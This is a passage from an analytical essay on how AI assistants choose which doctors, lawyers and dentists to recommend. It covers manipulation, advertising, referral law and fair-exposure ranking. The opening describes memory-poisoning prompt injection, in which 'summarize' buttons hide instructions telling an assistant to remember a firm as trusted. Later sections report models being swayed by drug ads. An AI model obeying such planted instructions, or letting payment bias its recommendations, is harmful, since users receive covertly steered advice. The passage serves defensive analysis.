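Microsoft (2026) searched emailed links for such attempts over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses rather than criminal gangs. Buttons that offered to summarize a page contained hidden instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The industries included health, finance and legal services. A user who clicked such a button on a law firm's blog might ask for a lawyer weeks later and not know why the assistant suggested that firm.

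Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how often they changed a recommendation. The attempts' success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. Its defenses include filtering out known attacks, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and letting users see and delete what the assistant has saved.

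Separation is the most important of these defenses, but these buttons partly defeat it because the hidden text arrives as though the user had typed it. An assistant should therefore ask before saving any preference for a particular provider. "Remember that Dr. Lee is my dentist" is a reasonable request, and a user who made it will not mind confirming it.

### Defenses and what gets past them

An assistant should treat everything it retrieves as evidence and never as an instruction. This keeps it from obeying instructions on a page to recommend the page's owner, but false evidence on the page can still mislead it. In an offline experiment, *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) showed that pages containing no instructions to the AI could still move a product to first place.

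The simplest rule for judging evidence is to discount any ranking that a provider publishes about itself. A firm's website is a good source for its opening hours, fees and the languages its staff speak, because the firm knows these things and a customer would soon discover a lie, but not for the claim that the firm is the best in town. Assistants can easily apply this rule to a ranking on the firm's own site, but they will often miss one that the firm has arranged to have published elsewhere, whether by a friend or for a fee.

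A stricter rule is to require support from at least two independent sources. Suppose one in five pages praising a lawyer is misleading. If two pages were written independently, the chance that both are misleading is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second was copied from the first, the chance is still 20%, and ten more copies would not lower it. So the assistant must count independent sources instead of pages. It can compare wording and dates, follow links back to the original, and treat a press release and all the articles that repeat it as one source.

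Copying is harder to spot now that a language model can rewrite one claim in twenty styles, with nothing in the wording to show that the versions share an origin. The assistant can still check what facts each page adds. A rewritten press release contains only the same few facts as the original, while a reporter who has read the court file will usually include something the firm's release left out.

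The assistant should judge a source by who published it, because an official tone is easy to imitate. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study in which 20 models accepted medical errors more often when the errors appeared in realistic doctors' notes than in social media posts. A business could exploit the same weakness with a directory that looks like a government register.

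Registry checks are the hardest defense to get around, because a business can't add itself to a medical board's records by publishing a web page. They remove invented doctors and, if the assistant checks contact details too, many impersonators. But they don't show which of two licensed doctors has bought reviews.

Excluding every provider without independent praise would favor large, well-known practices. A good family doctor who opened a practice last year may have no press coverage and four reviews. The assistant should require independent support before it calls a provider better than others. To include a provider on a list, it should need only the official record and evidence that the provider does the work the user needs.

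Suppose a user asks for the best estate lawyer in Boise for a family farm. The assistant finds a blog post in which a firm ranks itself first, the firm's press release on a news site, and a directory entry with the same wording. It also finds a local newspaper article about a farm dispute that a different lawyer handled. All three pages about the firm originate with the firm. The newspaper article is independent, but it is evidence of the second lawyer's experience with farms, not of skill. If the state bar lists both as active, the assistant can name both, mention the second lawyer's reported farm case, and leave out the first firm's claim to be the best.

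### Honest publicity and deception

The first firm may still be excellent. Good lawyers advertise too, and there is nothing wrong with wanting to be recommended. A small practice that explains its work clearly online makes a good referral easier. Martinez proposes judging an optimized page by whether it is truthful, keeps its original meaning after rewriting, discloses what it should, and is free of hidden instructions.

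By this standard, a clinic that lists its fees and the languages its doctors speak is helping everyone, even if it does so only to attract AI assistants. It is also honest for a clinic to ask all its patients for reviews. It is dishonest for a clinic to write the reviews itself or to hide instructions in a page, even if everything else on the page is true. A self-published ranking may be sincere, but it misleads readers if it looks like the work of an independent reviewer.

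When an assistant suspects deception, it should discount the suspicious evidence but be slow to exclude the provider. It usually can't tell who posted a fake review, and if it automatically excluded providers with fake praise, a rival could post some to get a provider removed. It should also avoid telling the user that a provider faked its reviews unless a regulator or court has found that it did, because the accusation could be defamatory. It can instead say that it gave the reviews little weight because it could not confirm that they came from real customers.

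## Keeping advertising and referral payments out of the choice

Businesses that want an assistant to recommend them can try to deceive it, or they can pay its developer or a company that supplies it with names. A provider who pays may be good, but the payment gives the developer or supplier a reason to name that provider even when another would suit the user better.

### How money reaches a referral

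| Route | Who pays | What the money can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ad beside the answer | The provider pays the developer | The user sees an extra name; the recommended names stay the same if the two systems are truly separate |
| Paid placement in the answer | The provider pays the developer | Which names the model recommends, or how warmly it describes them |
| Commission on bookings | The provider or a booking site pays the developer when a user books | The developer earns more by favoring providers who pay |
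| Paid directory listing | The provider pays the directory | Who appears on the pages the assistant reads |
| Partner app inside the assistant | The provider may pay the app's owner | Which providers the app can suggest |

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) calls paid placement "generative" advertising because the model writes its answer from both the user's question and a sponsor's information. The paper also describes paid visibility, in which commercial deals lead an AI system to use some sources over others. Users would struggle to notice this, since the model might choose fairly among pages that were selected because of those deals.

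Commissions give an assistant's operator a strong incentive to bias recommendations, because small biases add up. Suppose an assistant makes a million dental referrals a month and its operator earns $20 whenever a user books with a participating dentist. Steering 5% of those users to bookings with participating dentists would earn the operator another $1 million a month, and no individual user could detect the change. Charging every participating dentist the same commission removes the incentive to favor one over another, but not the incentive to favor them over dentists who don't participate. Commissions also discourage advice that leads to no booking, such as telling a tenant that a legal aid office will take the case for free.

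Money can influence which names a partner app recommends even if the AI developer receives none of it. Driscoll (2026), in *What to Look for When AI Recommends a Lawyer*, explains that the Best Lawyers app in ChatGPT answers from that company's own directory instead of the open web. The company researches the lawyers and updates the directory every year, so the names are probably more reliable than ones a model produces from memory, but the app can't recommend a good lawyer who isn't listed. The article, which appears on the company's own site, doesn't discuss whether lawyers pay the company for anything or whether payment affects the order of results.

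### What developers have promised

When OpenAI announced its test of ads in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, it promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Labeled ads would appear below the answer for adults in the US on the free and cheapest paid plans, but not near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics."

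OpenAI's ad sales reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and ads were available in 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice in ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). On July 23, SE Ranking, a marketing-software company that sells ad tracking, collected ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in the US. It found ads on 28.69% of answers in its healthcare category, compared with 25.94% overall. OpenAI still excludes ads from personal health conversations, but SE Ranking did not include the prompts in its report, so readers can't tell whether any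 ads appeared beside such conversations.

In August OpenAI still barred ads for legal services, but the November 20 version of its *Ad policies* (2026) allows licensed US lawyers to advertise, including for immigration and personal injury work. US dentists, hospitals and financial planners can also advertise if OpenAI approves them. Ads remain barred from conversations about a sensitive health condition, serious financial hardship or "urgent legal jeopardy."

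Under these rules, a user who asks ChatGPT for a dentist or an estate lawyer may well see an ad. A cancer patient looking for a surgeon should not, nor should someone who says they have a deportation hearing tomorrow. But OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what the user discloses, so if someone facing the same hearing types only "immigration lawyer near me," the system has little basis for withholding ads.

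OpenAI still makes a separate promise that ads won't influence answers. The "No other objectives" section of its Model Spec commits the company to optimizing responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that in ChatGPT the company will never use system messages, its behind-the-scenes instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise covers OpenAI's own products. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to follow the same principles but does not require them to, so a lawyer directory could run a chatbot on an OpenAI model and have it favor lawyers who pay.

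Outsiders can't easily verify that ChatGPT's answers are independent of its ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets the conversation and runs the ad auctions. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the conversation's context and intent among the signals that determine which ad appears. This is compatible with the promise of independence as long as the ad system receives information from the conversation but sends none back to the model writing the answer. In August, OpenAI announced plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach ChatGPT's users, which could make that separation harder to maintain.

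Other developers have made different choices. Anthropic used its 2026 Super Bowl commercials to promise that Claude would stay free of ads, according to pharmaphorum's *Pharma's search loophole is a preview of what comes next*. Google shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search product. In a sample from August, Adthena's *Pharma in Google AI Mode* found ads for Zocdoc, a doctor-booking site, beside health-related questions. Adthena sells ad-tracking services, but its own data suggest such ads were rare. In the second quarter, only 0.38% of Google's AI results for healthcare queries carried ads.

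### An experiment with drug ads

The most informative test of how ads affect a model's choices concerns drugs. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026. They gave 33 cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiment, each model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient, sometimes seeing only the case and sometimes seeing a real drug ad immediately before it. The ad was clearly labeled and did not ask the model to recommend the product.

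*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the ad and 35% without it. On net, the ad shifted about a fifth of the 65% of responses that favored another drug without it (12.6 / 65 ≈ 19%).

The models differed greatly. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a physician's summary of the study, reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. All the models were versions from February 2026, so newer ones may rank differently.

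When the models explained their choices freely, only 29.9% of the responses mentioned the ad. But responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses. The ads mostly shifted the choice among acceptable treatments, which makes their influence hard to detect from any one answer. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs.

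The study tested no doctors, lawyers or other providers, so its results don't show how far an ad would shift a referral. The effect might be larger, because a model has much less information about most dentists than about common drugs, and the ad could be the most detailed text in its input. Checking each dentist against outside records might reduce the effect. Choosing among several qualified dentists resembles the drug task in that any of the names would look reasonable.

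The experiment shows that a label offers little protection once a model reads the ad. It does not show that ads change ChatGPT's answers in practice, because the researchers put the ad in the prompt, whereas OpenAI says it displays ads separately from the answer. But ChatGPT could read an ad if a user asks about it through the "Ask ChatGPT" feature. OpenAI says on a help page that later chats can refer back to that conversation if the user has chat history turned on, so a dentist's advertising copy might still be available to the model when the user asks for a dentist weeks later.

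In an experiment on sponsored products, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that asking for a neutral comparison table cut open models' sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. Few users would think to ask for one, but a developer could have the assistant compare providers this way by default. Asking for a table did not work for harmful sponsored products, and a table can't help if the sponsor has already chosen which providers it includes.

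### How the law treats paid referrals

Professional and consumer laws restricted paid recommendations long before AI assistants existed. How well they fit an assistant depends on whom they bind.

| Law | Whom it binds | Does it cover an assistant's paid referral? |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rule 7.2 | Lawyers, in states that have adopted a version of it | Plainly covers the lawyer who pays; does not cover the developer |
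| US Anti-Kickback Statute | Anyone who pays or receives the money | May cover it if a federal health program pays for the care; otherwise does not |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act and Endorsement Guides | Most businesses, including developers | The Act plainly covers hidden paid placement; the Guides may |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses dealing with EU consumers | Plainly covers hidden advertising; its specific rule on paid ranking may apply |

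Rule 7.2 lets lawyers pay the reasonable cost of advertising but, with a few exceptions, forbids them to give anything of value for a recommendation. The ABA's official comments define a recommendation as endorsing or vouching for a lawyer's abilities or other professional qualities. They also let lawyers buy client leads, but not from a company that gives the impression that it is recommending the lawyer or has analyzed the person's legal problem to choose the lawyer. An assistant that names an estate lawyer after a user describes their family farm gives that impression, so a lawyer who paid to be named would almost certainly break the rule.

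A labeled ad below the answer is probably acceptable advertising. But when a system uses the conversation to select the ad, users may reasonably think it has matched a lawyer to their problem, and a state bar could object to that.

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully pay or accept anything of value for referring patients or recommending services that Medicare, Medicaid or another federal program covers. Its wording would cover a secret payment to have an assistant recommend a heart surgeon to Medicare patients. Whether it covers booking commissions is less clear. In 2019 the health department's inspector general said it would not penalize an online directory that charged doctors per click or booking, partly because the fees did not depend on how much federal business the doctors received. That opinion protects only the company that asked for it. The statute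 doesn't apply to payments for recommending a cosmetic dentist whose patients pay for themselves, although some state laws may.

The FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices is broad enough to cover a developer that presents paid names as its honest choice. The FTC has already applied the ban to a similar practice. In 2020 the student-loan comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle charges that it sold positions in rankings it called objective. The FTC's Endorsement Guides also require people who endorse a product to disclose connections to the seller that their audience wouldn't expect. It is less certain that an AI model counts as an endorser, but this may matter little because the Act applies anyway.

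The EU directive bans search results that conceal a payment for an ad or a higher ranking. It covers services as well as goods. A court would probably apply this ban to an assistant that searches the web and returns a list of solicitors. An answer from memory is harder to call a search result, but the directive's general ban on hiding commercial intent would still cover such an answer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that consumer authorities in the US and the EU have been very active against misleading advertising.

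### Disclosure or a ban

These consumer laws mostly require disclosure, so a developer could sell labeled places in the answer and still comply. The best argument for allowing this is that ads pay for free access, which matters most to people who can't afford a subscription. Ads can also help a new dentist with no reviews reach patients whom an assistant would otherwise send to established practices. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. If a ban moved the money to directories and marketing consultants, users might know less about who had paid.

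The case for a ban is that disclosure doesn't tell users how to correct for the payment. Someone who learns that a payment influenced a list of three lawyers still doesn't know which lawyers would otherwise have been on it. Disclosure may even make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which advisers earned more when the people they advised guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

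The ban seems right for the choice of names, and disclosure is enough for ads outside the answer. This keeps most of the benefits of advertising, since the new dentist can still buy a labeled ad and the developer can still use ads to fund a free service. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* cites stricter guidance from medical journal editors, who advise against selling ads to appear next to editorial content about the same product. By that standard, a dentist's ad shouldn't appear beneath an answer recommending dentists, though it could appear beneath one about toothpaste.

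To enforce the ban, a developer should keep ads and payment data away from the model until it has chosen the names. The system can then add booking links, including any that earn a commission, without changing the list or its order. The developer also has to keep advertising and commission revenue out of the model's training signals, or the model may learn to favor paying providers even when its input contains no ads.

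A developer can't control the fees that providers pay to outside directories, but it does choose its partners. Before accepting an app like the one from Best Lawyers, it can require the company to disclose whether payment affects which providers are listed or their order. If the company won't answer, the assistant can still use its directory to find candidates but should ignore its rankings.

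## Choosing which qualified providers to name

An assistant that has screened out invented, unlicensed and paid-for names will often have more good candidates than it can name. A city may have 40 dentists who would suit a user equally well, and an answer has room for perhaps three. Unless the developer spreads recommendations among them, the assistant will tend to name the best-known practices every time.

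### How a few providers get most of the mentions

A busy practice collects more reviews, local articles and directory entries than a quiet one, so an assistant that searches the web is more likely to find and name it. Some users who see the name book an appointment, and a few of them post reviews, which makes the practice even easier to find when the next user asks.

Popularity can reinforce itself like this even when quality hardly differs. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let about 14,000 people listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds," where people could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Visible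 counts made downloads more unequal, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere. If the same is true of dentists, the practices at the top of a city's lists are probably decent, but many practices lower down may be just as good and have had less luck early on.

For assistants, there is evidence on separate links of this loop. On the link from prominence to recommendation, Ibrahim and Zaki found that the restaurants models recommended had far more reviews than the typical restaurant but hardly better ratings. The ratings gap was at most 0.11 stars, but even that might be a big difference because star ratings bunch together near the top of the scale. They therefore also measured both gaps in standard deviations. The gap was 0.93 to 1.21 standard deviations for reviews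 and only 0.22 to 0.35 for ratings.

There is less evidence on whether recommendations bring in customers. *Invisible to the Machine* cites a 2026 study by Iannelli and Ai, who combined people's browsing records with their assistant conversations. When an assistant recommended a brand to people who had shown no earlier interest in it, their searches for that brand rose by 4.3 percentage points. Searches don't always lead to bookings, though, and nobody seems to have tracked people from an assistant's recommendation to a booking with a doctor or lawyer.

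Search engines have a similar loop, but a language model also draws on what it learned in training. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 questions based on real Italian searches to GPT, Gemini and Perplexity models and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people searched Google for its name. Brands in the most popular fifth got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions as the average brand. Turning on web search did not reduce this advantage, perhaps partly because the model often starts its search with brands it learned in training. For travel questions, GPT's first query, written before it had read any results, contained 45% of the most popular brands it went on to mention, but only 7% of the least popular ones. The difference was much smaller for insurance.

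Monaco and colleagues also tested the effect of a brand's name separately from its merits. They gave four models five product pages to rank, and on one page they changed only the names. That page ranked 0.44 places lower under an invented brand than under its real one. Rewriting the text to appeal to AI systems, without changing any facts, moved it by about 0.02 places. A newly opened clinic is in much the same position as the invented brand, because the model has never encountered its name.

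### Measuring concentration

Three measures describe how unevenly mentions fall.

A provider's *share of mentions* is its number of mentions divided by everyone's.

The *Gini coefficient* compares every provider with every other. If there are *n* providers, provider *i* has *xᵢ* mentions and the average is *x̄*, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

It is 0 when all providers have the same number of mentions and approaches 1 when a single provider out of many has them all.

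The *Herfindahl index*, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, is the sum of the providers' squared shares. With shares in percent, it reaches 10,000 when one provider has a 100% share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives a figure that is easier to picture, the number of providers with equal shares that would produce the same index.

Suppose 1,000 users ask for a dentist, each gets three names, and 40 dentists are equally qualified. That makes 3,000 mentions to distribute.

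| | The same three dentists every time | Three dentists at random for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions per dentist | 1,000 for three dentists, none for 37 | About 75 for each (1,000 × 3/40) |
| Typical share, for a dentist on the list | 33.3% | 2.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.925 | About 0.06 |
| Herfindahl index | 3,333 (like three equal dentists) | About 250 (like 40 equal dentists) |

In the random column, most dentists would get between 58 and 92 mentions, and these small differences are due to chance. No user is worse off in either case, because all 40 dentists are equally good.

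The Gini coefficient can be misleading when it excludes providers who were never named, which matters for reading the audits below. If an auditor counts only the dentists who appeared in at least one answer, the fixed list has a Gini of 0, or perfect equality, because its three dentists have 1,000 mentions each and the other 37 aren't counted.

### The Bali audit

An auditor needs a complete list of the market to count the providers that assistants never name. For *Invisible to the Machine*, the company Norly compiled one from Google's listings, covering 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in Canggu and Ubud, two areas of Bali. Norly then wrote 96 questions in the voices of eight kinds of customer, such as a remote worker who needs a quiet café with good wifi. It asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity models these questions repeatedly, with search on, and collected 2,208 answers over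 seven days.

The assistants made 9,791 recommendations, which went to just 689 venues. They never recommended the other 85.6% of venues on the full list. Many of those were small places with little to attract a visitor, but even among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, 72.6% were never recommended. If the assistants had drawn the same number of names at random from the full list, only about 13% of venues would have been left out, so the number of questions can't explain the gap. A random draw is too strict a standard, though, because a bakery doesn't suit a group looking for a bar at midnight, and eight kinds of customer don't represent everyone who eats in Bali.

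The assistants left out most of the market but spread their recommendations fairly widely among the venues they did name. The most recommended venue, a coffee shop in Ubud, received 1.9% of all recommendations, and the top 25 together received 28.5%. The Gini coefficient was 0.67 among venues with at least one recommendation, and about 0.95 when the 4,087 venues with none are included.

Having a website and more reviews predicted whether a venue appeared, while its star rating predicted only whether it came first. The table gives the odds ratios, where 1 means no relationship and 2 means double the odds. For reviews, mentions and star ratings, the ratios compare venues one standard deviation apart.

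| Characteristic | Appearing in an answer | Coming first, among venues in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| More reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Prices listed on Google | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| More mentions on other websites | 1.44 | 0.92 (could be chance) |
| Higher star rating | 0.89 (could be chance) | 1.17 |

The number of reviews was a stronger predictor than the rating, even of which business came first. Ratings probably matter so little to whether a business is named at all because the model picks from the businesses its search finds. A café with 4.9 stars and no website gives the search tool little to find, so the model never gets to consider its rating. But a café may have a website, many reviews and loyal customers all because it is well run. Search probably also explains the audit's 93 recommendations of closed venues, which involved only 14 businesses, because the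 records that made them visible were still online.

Norly sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to restaurants and hotels, so it benefits from a finding that reviews and web presence determine who appears. But it published its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, and it reported less convenient results. It had expected a listing in Foursquare's open database of places to help, and found no benefit. Someone without a product to sell should still repeat the audit, preferably in a market for professionals. Results from Bali's tourist restaurants may not hold in a field like dentistry, which has fewer providers and has official records of who they are.

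### Whether the winner takes all

Other audits in 2026 examined brands and large companies. At first sight they disagree about how concentrated AI recommendations are.

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports the most reassuring figures, from tracking ten brands in each of five industries. In February and again in September, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity answered 250 questions five times each, and only Perplexity searched the web. Within an industry, the Gini coefficient for mentions averaged 0.30, where 0 means all brands were mentioned equally often. Mentions were more evenly spread than revenue. Among ten software companies, the Gini was 0.81 for revenue and 0.19 for recommendations, and HubSpot appeared more often than Salesforce, which has more than ten times its revenue. Żatuchin suggests that training rewards models for giving balanced lists, but did not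 test this.

That result may not apply to dentists, for two reasons. First, Żatuchin, who also works at a company called Rankfor.AI, tracked mostly leading brands, so the audit can't measure what happens to small ones. Second, the average over many questions hides how concentrated the answers to each one are. For 204 of the 250 questions in February, at least one tracked brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers. A large software company can be missing from the answers to one kind of question and dominate the answers to another, but a dentist in Boise depends almost entirely on a single question, so concentration within that question matters most.

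Small companies fared much worse in a larger audit by Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. It sorted 533 brands into five levels of prominence and covered about 37,000 runs of OpenAI and Anthropic models with search. Every brand in the top two levels appeared at least once in the material the models retrieved, but about half of the specialist and regional brands never did. Some of those absences are correct, since a French accounting product is no use to most British firms. Once a leading brand had appeared, the models recommended it 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 37% to 52% for the established challengers just below. Jack and colleagues work for a commercial firm, Unusual, and wrote the paper partly as advice to marketers.

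Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, doubt that models favor popular brands. They asked six models, without search, to recommend products such as cordless drills and cruises. A market-research firm's measure of how readily consumers think of a brand was a poor predictor of whether the models recommended it. Disney's cruise line, for example, scored highly but was almost never recommended. This seems to contradict Monaco and colleagues, but they measured popularity by how often people search for a brand on Google. Malthouse and colleagues found that this measure was the best predictor of a prominent recommendation. Models seem to favor names that people look up and write about, which are not always the names with the most customers.

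### How much the answers vary

Assistants vary the names they give, but not in a way that gives every qualified provider a chance of being named, so the variation doesn't solve the problem.

The Bali audit measured variation with the *Jaccard index*, the number of names two lists share divided by the number of distinct names across both. Two lists of five with two names in common score 2/8, or 0.25. When Norly asked the same assistant the same question again, the average was 0.45 for Gemini, 0.40 for Perplexity, 0.29 for ChatGPT and 0.22 for Claude, which could make only two searches per answer. Rewording the question usually changed the list more than repeating it did. A repeat two weeks later differed no more than a repeat in the same week, so the variation was mostly chance rather than a change in what the assistants tended to recommend. Even so, the assistants kept drawing from the same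 small pool of 689 venues.

For well-known products, even this variation can disappear. Malthouse and colleagues asked for a cordless drill 240 times, and each list had the same five brands, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi.

Differences between assistants spread mentions a little further. In Żatuchin's audit, the three systems agreed on the most frequent brand for 57.2% of questions in February and 60.8% in September. In Bali, only eight venues were in the top 20 of all four assistants. A provider that one assistant doesn't name may therefore be named often by another. Still, if three assistants each had a fixed list of three dentists, with no overlap, nine dentists would share the patients and the other 31 would get none.

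### Fair exposure

Computer scientists studied this problem in search rankings well before people asked chatbots for recommendations. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of six job applicants, three men and three women. The men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts all the men first. Under a standard assumption about how attention declines with rank, the women then get about 45% less attention than the men (the paper puts the gap at 30%), although their scores are only 0.03 lower on average.

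An assistant's list of three names is even harsher than the standard formula, because the fourth provider gets no attention instead of 43% as much as the first.

Singh and Joachims propose treating the order as a set of probabilities instead of a fixed list, and choosing the probabilities that serve users best while meeting a fairness rule. Giving the men and the women equal exposure lowered their measure of usefulness from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of 0.4%. The same rule reduces usefulness much more when quality really differs. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still put an irrelevant applicant in about every second place.

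Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, spread attention over time. No single list can be fair, because someone has to come first, but a long series of lists can be. Their rule is that each candidate's total attention should be proportional to their total relevance:

(total attention of A) / (total relevance of A) = (total attention of B) / (total relevance of B).

The system keeps a running count and moves up whoever is furthest behind, as long as the quality of the current list stays above the developer's minimum. When all candidates are equally relevant, this becomes simple rotation and doesn't make the results worse for users. Biega and colleagues tested the system on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong. Many listings had tied or nearly tied ratings, so the system could rotate them through the top place for a long time before it had to show anyone a lower-rated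 apartment.

*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) explains that ranking candidates strictly by merit lets a tiny lead grow through repeated exposure, even though it never puts a worse candidate above a better one. Requiring similar exposure for similar relevance prevents that. However, *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) proves that equal exposure can still leave some candidates with much less benefit than others. Two dentists with 75 mentions each will not get the same number of patients if one of them is always listed third, so the assistant should vary the order as well as the names.

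### Ways to spread the mentions

The developer first sets a minimum standard, using the earlier checks on a dentist's license, location, disciplinary record and relevant work. Fame should play no part. The assistant then chooses at random among the dentists who meet the standard. The candidates should come from the licensing register where possible, because a random choice among five practices found by a web search spreads the mentions among only those five. A second search tool also helps. In the audit by Jack and colleagues, 60% of the specialist brands that appeared at all did so only when the models used outside search tools instead of their developers' own.

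The system then draws three names. Ordinary software should do this, since a model told to choose at random may still pick familiar names more often. To avoid running the slower checks on every provider, the system can draw first, run those checks on only the three drawn, and replace anyone who fails. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a question sees the same list.

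**A weighted draw.** Candidates are seldom exactly equal, but the evidence is often too thin to rank them, as with the two Denver doctors whose ratings could not be told apart. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that the order should reflect this uncertainty. If A has a 60% chance of being better than B, a fair system puts A first about 60% of the time. In their example, two items have average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars from ten reviews each. Assuming that individual reviews vary by about one star, the first item has about a 59% chance of being better, but a system that sorts by rating would put it first every time.

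A simple way to do this is to draw a plausible true rating for each dentist, with new draws for each user, and name the three dentists with the highest draws. The range of plausible ratings is wide for a dentist with few reviews and narrow for one with many, so a dentist with many excellent reviews will appear often and a new dentist will appear sometimes.

**Rotation.** Keeping a running count of mentions, as in the method of Biega and colleagues, evens out the chance differences that a random draw leaves. In the example with 40 dentists, each would get exactly 75 mentions. The developer has to store the counts and decide what to count. If a dental chain employs ten of the 40 dentists, counting by dentist gives it a quarter of the mentions, while counting by practice gives it much less. Counting by dentist seems better for users, because a chain with ten dentists can see more patients.

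**Capacity limits.** Suppose 300 of the 1,000 users book with a dentist on their list. With a fixed list, each of the three practices gets about 100 new patients. With a random draw, each of the 40 gets seven or eight. A popular practice may be unable to take 100, and the patients who book last will wait longest. The assistant could skip practices that are not accepting new patients or are booked up for weeks, and limit how often it names any one practice in a month. But it will often lack this information, and practices have a reason to say they have room even when they don't.

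**Questions about the user's needs.** Someone who asks only for "a good dentist" gives an assistant no reason to look past the famous practices. Malthouse and colleagues found that the tool brand Craftsman never appeared when they asked only for a drill. When they described the buyer, such as a hobbyist who learns from YouTube and builds things on weekends, it appeared in 35.4% of lists. Describing the buyer raised L.L.Bean's hiking jackets only from 0% to 5.4%. Monaco and colleagues found that short descriptions of the buyer weakened the advantage of popular brands by a modest 9% to 18%, although the smallest of these drops could be chance.

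An assistant could ask whether the patient is a child, is afraid of dentists, needs an evening appointment or has a particular insurer. The answers might narrow 40 dentists to eight who suit that patient better, and other patients would get a different eight. Asking these questions is the only remedy here that helps both users and lesser-known providers, so it should come before any draw. The registry check still has to follow, because narrow questions are also easier to manipulate.

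### The objection that users deserve the best

One objection to choosing at random among qualified dentists is that the assistant works for the patient, who asked for the best dentist and did not agree to a random choice. On this view, the assistant should not recommend a second choice in order to be fair to dentists.

The objection is right when the assistant can tell who is best. If adjusted figures reliably show that one heart surgeon's patients die half as often as another's, the assistant shouldn't send any patient to the second surgeon for the sake of fairness. The draw should include only providers for whom the evidence shows no difference that matters to the user.

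The assistant can still use a draw for most professions, because it rarely has such evidence. The fixed list defended in the objection usually contains the best-documented providers, and these were hardly better than the rest in the restaurant data.

When evidence is weak, a weighted draw gives users somewhat worse results on average than sorting by expected quality, as Singh and colleagues accept. In their example of two options rated 3.9 and 3.8 stars, a user would get the lower-rated option first about 41% of the time. That option is expected to be 0.1 stars worse, so the average loss is about 0.04 stars. They also tested fairer rankings on film recommendations and on a system that recommended papers to attendees of a 2020 computer science conference, and users lost little in either case. But a poor dentist can do more lasting damage than a poor film, so dentists should have to meet a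 higher standard before they are included in a draw.

A stronger objection is that popularity carries some information. A dentist with 4.6 stars from 400 reviews is a safer choice than one with 4.6 stars from six. A nervous patient may reasonably want the safer one, and the assistant should respect that preference if the patient states it. For everyone else, a cautious developer could fill two of the three places with well-documented dentists and draw the third at random from the remaining 38. Each of those 38 would then get about 26 mentions per 1,000 users, which is far fewer than the other two would get but may be enough to start a practice.

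Those first patients also help later users. An assistant that always names the same three dentists collects no information about the other 37, and if the best dentist in the city is among them, nobody who relies on the assistant will find out.

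## Telling the user what was checked and what was not

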